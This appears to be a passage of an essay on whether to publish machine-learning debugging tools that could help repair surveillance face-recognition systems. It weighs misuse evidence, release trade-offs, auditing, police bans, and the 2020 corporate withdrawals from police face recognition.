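The Spotlight paper predicts that people are unlikely to use its method for surveillance, so testing that claim requires evidence about what people do.

In the largest study of the links between computer vision and surveillance, published in *Nature* in 2025, Kalluri and colleagues analyzed more than 19,000 computer vision papers and 23,000 patents that cited such papers. They read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. They also found that the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance grew fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

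With a sample of 100, the true share of papers could be from about 83% to 94%, which hardly affects the argument. The breadth of the category matters more, because extracting data about a human body includes both finding tumours in a scan and testing whether a classifier is fair to Asian women. A patent doesn't show that anyone built the invention or that police bought it. The study also didn't separate debugging tools from other research, so it doesn't measure how often people use them on surveillance systems.

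Kalluri and colleagues' findings suggest that much of computer vision concerns people, so many of the models that need debugging do too. This undermines one reason for thinking misuse unlikely, which is that surveillance is too small a part of the field for a general debugging tool to be used there often.

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) offer a more direct way to judge the likelihood of malicious use. They ask whether a system could serve a harmful purpose at all (plausibility), how well it would do so (performance), and whether anyone uses it that way (observed use). They designed the framework for general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots and explicitly excluded systems built for one narrow harmful task. A debugging method is neither, but the three questions still apply well enough.

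It is easy to show that misuse is plausible. Goldstein and Sastry think success at a closely related task can be enough. For example, a system that designs harmless new chemicals could plausibly design dangerous ones. Researchers have already used debugging tools to find weak spots in a face classifier and a comment filter, so they don't need to test the tools on a real surveillance system to show that misuse is plausible there.

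The performance question is harder, because a tool matters only if it works better than what people already have. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise hadn't compared the chatbot with an ordinary web search, and follow-up studies that made such comparisons had less clear results.

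Debugging tools don't look very powerful by this standard. Chen and colleagues found that images from weak slices improved their models by only one to three points more than the same number of random images did. In the tests reported in *CB-SLICE*, the Spotlight recovered planted failures about as badly as k-means, a standard clustering method that ignores the model's errors. (The Spotlight did better than a different clustering method in its makers' own tests, which measured loss instead of known failures.)

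Surveillance companies also have simpler options than tools that discover failures. The *FunFace* researchers randomly rotated their training faces, added noise and covered parts with rectangles to imitate masks, glasses and hats. On a benchmark of tiny, blurry faces, retraining an earlier method with these distortions raised its score from 72.0% to 73.0%. Their complete method scored 73.3%, so most of the gain came from distortions that an engineer could easily think of. A discovery tool would help most with failures that nobody would guess.

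To assess observed use, Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking who misuses a system, for what, and how often. Companies can monitor their own services, journalists can investigate, and researchers can look for patterns in databases of incidents. These methods don't work well for debugging tools, because nobody monitors a program that runs on its user's own computer, and debugging doesn't produce an incident for anyone to report. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that the tools aren't being misused.

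Predictions of how a technology will be misused can be unreliable. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US analysts in the 1980s worried that if encryption code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into American networks. That didn't happen, but criminals did use encryption to hide their activities.

The word "malicious" also fits badly, because an engineer at a police supplier who investigates why the software misses faces seen from the side would call the work quality control. If that counts as misuse, then misuse of failure-finding in general is almost certain, because companies fixed their errors on masked faces within months and now advertise their results on difficult images. It is not known whether any of them used the Spotlight or a similar academic tool.

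### Deciding whether to release a tool

Researchers know none of this precisely when they decide whether to publish. In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when publishing AI research helps defenders more than attackers. They argued that it depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and can use it, and on whether defenders can find and spread a fix. Publishing often helps defenders more in software security, where a company can send a patch to millions of computers. They warned AI researchers not to assume that the same openness suits their field, because many harms from AI can't be patched this way.

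Fixes made with a debugging tool may benefit the operators of a surveillance system rather than the people it watches, because those people have nothing they can install in response.

A team deciding whether to release a tool should first ask what the tool adds to existing methods. If an existing method such as clustering finds nearly the same failures, withholding the tool protects hardly anyone. The team should also consider who could use it. A tool that needs no expertise helps a small clinic more than a surveillance company with fifty engineers, while a tool that needs millions of labeled faces helps the company more.

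The kind of error developers fix also matters, because reducing false matches mostly protects bystanders, while reducing missed matches mostly helps the operator. Finally, people can live with a system's mistakes more easily if they can contest them. Someone wrongly arrested in Kentucky can sue, but a dissident correctly identified in a dictatorship has no mistake to contest and probably no court that would hear a complaint.

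As an invented example, suppose 1,000 organisations would use a tool each year. 990 have harmless systems, and each prevents one serious error, such as a missed diagnosis, that it wouldn't have caught otherwise. The other ten are surveillance operators, and each identifies 200 more peaceful protesters after repairing its system. Each would have identified 160 of those 200 with existing methods, so the tool adds 40 per operator, or 400 in total. If a serious error and an identified protester count equally, releasing the tool prevents 990 harms and causes 400.

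| | First estimate | Existing methods find only half | Identified protesters count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors prevented | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Protesters identified because of the tool | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Weight of each identification | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Net benefit | 590 | −10 | −210 |

The result reverses if existing methods would have found only 100 of each operator's 200 protesters. The tool then identifies another 100 per operator, and the harm slightly outweighs the benefit. The harm also outweighs the benefit if each identification counts as much as three missed diagnoses because the protesters face long prison terms without a fair trial.

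In all three columns, only 1% of users are surveillance operators, so misuse could fairly be called unlikely. Yet in two of them, releasing the tool does more harm than good. A single operator can affect far more people than a typical clinic, so the share of harmful users isn't enough to judge whether a tool should be released.

The first column probably describes the Spotlight best. Other methods already found similar failures, and its advantage over them was modest at best. Publishing it therefore seems reasonable, though the impact statement would have been more convincing if it had made this comparison. Publication might be harder to justify for a tool that found and repaired failures automatically, without labeled data or engineers.

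### Publish the tool and repair the system

The most common view among developers of these tools is that they should publish them and that system owners should fix the failures the tools find. People whom a system harms today can't wait for a political settlement. If police are going to use face recognition to search for a burglar, a model that can tell two Asian men apart might keep an innocent man from being jailed. Publication also lets civil rights groups use the same methods as large companies.

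Defenders of police use of face recognition add that missed matches also harm people. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the Indiana State Police had used the face search service Clearview to solve a shooting within 20 minutes from a bystander's video. The gunman wasn't in the government's databases. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a study of whether chatbots help with surveillance, notes that people also justify face recognition as a way to identify dead soldiers and document war crimes. Someone who holds this view would want even a surveillance system to miss fewer faces.

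*A Mulching Proposal*, a satirical paper from 2019, attacks the idea that fixing an algorithm's flaws is enough. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin imagine a company whose algorithm selects elderly people for drones to collect and turn into food. They check the algorithm for bias, find some, and propose ways to make the system fairer, more transparent and more accountable. The revised system treats demographic groups more equally but still kills elderly people.

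A defender of police face recognition can fairly reply that the satire depends on a purpose that could never be good, whereas finding a kidnapped child is worth doing well. The satire still shows that a lower bias score can't settle whether repairing a police system is right, though it doesn't prove that the repair is wrong. A developer who mentions only fairness and robustness in an impact statement has left that question unanswered.

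Repair can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Raji and colleagues, who tested commercial products on celebrity faces, described a tension between representation and privacy. A fair test needs enough pictures of people from every group, so someone has to collect more pictures of groups that are already closely watched. Training a fairer model takes far more pictures than testing one. The Indiana case raises a similar privacy problem, because Clearview could find the gunman only by copying photographs of huge numbers of people from the internet without asking them.

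### Expose the failures without helping to fix them

An auditor who distrusts a system's purpose might measure and publish its errors without doing unpaid work to fix them for the vendor. The figures can support a lawsuit or help persuade a legislature. The British figures on false matches, for example, put pressure on the Home Office.

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* disputes the charge that measuring bias without correcting it is "ethically shallow". Its results show why measurement is useful. The most accurate of the three models it compared also changed its answers most often when only the skin colour changed, so a buyer who looked at accuracy alone would have chosen that model. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the study found no significant bias involving any particular pair of skin colours. The researchers describe their work as a foundation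 for later corrections, so they are postponing correction rather than refusing it.

The weakness of this position is that vendors can also use published audits to improve their products. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women fell sharply after an audit embarrassed the company, and the auditors could not have published the result without Amazon seeing it. Auditors can withhold some details, such as their test photographs. Raji and colleagues explain that this makes it harder for companies to tune their products to those photographs, but also makes the audit harder for others to check and trust.

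It is probably harder to report a failure without also helping to fix it when the failure comes from a discovery tool rather than a group-by-group test. If a group test shows that a product does badly on Black women, the vendor learns whom it fails but not why. A discovery tool might find that the product fails on faces turned away from a lamp, which would show the vendor what pictures to collect and the police where to hang the camera. This is a guess based on the kind of information each method produces, since the evidence on how companies respond comes from tests of groups that testers named in advance.

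Exposing a system's flaws without helping to fix them also lets those flaws keep harming people while the system remains in use. If an auditor knows how to stop a false match that keeps sending police to the wrong door, withholding the fix is hard to defend unless the exposure has a real chance of ending the system's use. An auditor could decide case by case, helping to reduce false matches but declining to help identify people in masks. However, a vendor may improve both with the same training run, so the two are easier to separate in a contract than in the model's training.

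### Ban the use, whatever its accuracy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Hassein would rather ban police use of face recognition. A ban would protect bystanders as well as protesters, and it wouldn't depend on police keeping to a strict threshold, which British forces did for only a month. It would also make debugging tools less risky to publish, because researchers could release them for hospitals and phones with less worry about police using them.

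Defenders of police use argue that a ban would stop police from using the technology to rescue children and solve shootings, even though better software and checks could reduce the errors the ban is meant to prevent. Their case is strongest for searches after a serious crime, when a judge must approve the search and an arrest requires other evidence. It is much weaker for cameras that scan everyone who walks past, because most of those people have no connection to any crime.

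Bans on facial recognition have also been evaded or relaxed. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had both restricted its use, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but allowed it again for some crimes in 2022. Evasion, however, is a problem for every position that relies on the police to obey a rule. Officers who get round a ban would presumably also get round a fair threshold or a requirement to find other evidence, and a search that breaks a ban is at least easier to recognise as a violation.

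The best position depends on the country as well as the software. There is a good case for repairing a system that searches for suspects in serious crimes if courts can punish its misuse. Where a government jails people for peaceful protest, a ban has no chance of passing, and the engineers who run the system may be the main readers of a published audit. A researcher there, or one whom such a government asks for help, can do little except refuse to help.

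### What happened after three companies withdrew

In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three large American companies said they would stop supplying face recognition to police, at least temporarily. Their later conduct is evidence of how well such refusals last.

| Company | What it said in June 2020 | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | It no longer offered general-purpose face recognition | Won a British government contract in 2023 for a biometric system that includes face matching |
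| Amazon | Police could not use its face recognition for one year | Extended the ban indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft | It would not sell to US police until a national law governed the technology | Restricted access to its face services in 2022 and tightened its terms for police in 2024 |

*The Verge* and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative group, reported that IBM's £54.7 million contract with the Home Office covered a platform for police and immigration officials. IBM replied that the system didn't carry out mass surveillance and that it was keeping its 2020 promise. It may be right about the promise if that covered only "general-purpose" facial recognition, but many people who applauded in 2020 probably didn't expect IBM to be matching faces for a police system three years later.

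Amazon's promise was also narrower than it sounded. From the start, it exempted organisations that look for trafficking victims and missing children. The ban covered only police use of Rekognition's face recognition, not the product's other image-analysis features. In January 2024, *FedScoop* reported that the US Justice Department had listed an early-stage FBI project to use Rekognition to find items such as weapons in pictures and video.

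Microsoft went beyond its original promise in 2022, when it began to retire, rather than repair, features that guessed a person's emotions, age and gender. It considered some of them scientifically doubtful or open to abuse. In 2024 it changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI service to bar US police from using the service for face recognition.

These refusals lasted longer than skeptics might have predicted, but police could still buy the technology from other companies. Britain's custody search ran on software from Cognitec, and its replacement comes from Idemia, neither of which had joined the withdrawal. The three companies that withdrew kept their own products away from some customers, which has moral value, and may have made the technology slightly less respectable. There is no good estimate of how many searches they prevented, if any.

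The makers of a debugging tool would find it harder to follow the example of Amazon and Microsoft, which know who their customers are and can close an account. A researcher who posts code can't identify its users or cut them off, and would have to refuse earlier, by declining to collaborate with a surveillance supplier, tune the tool for its cameras or take a job there. An expert's help with an unfamiliar tool can be more useful than the code itself, so withholding that help may be the most useful step left to a researcher who has already published.
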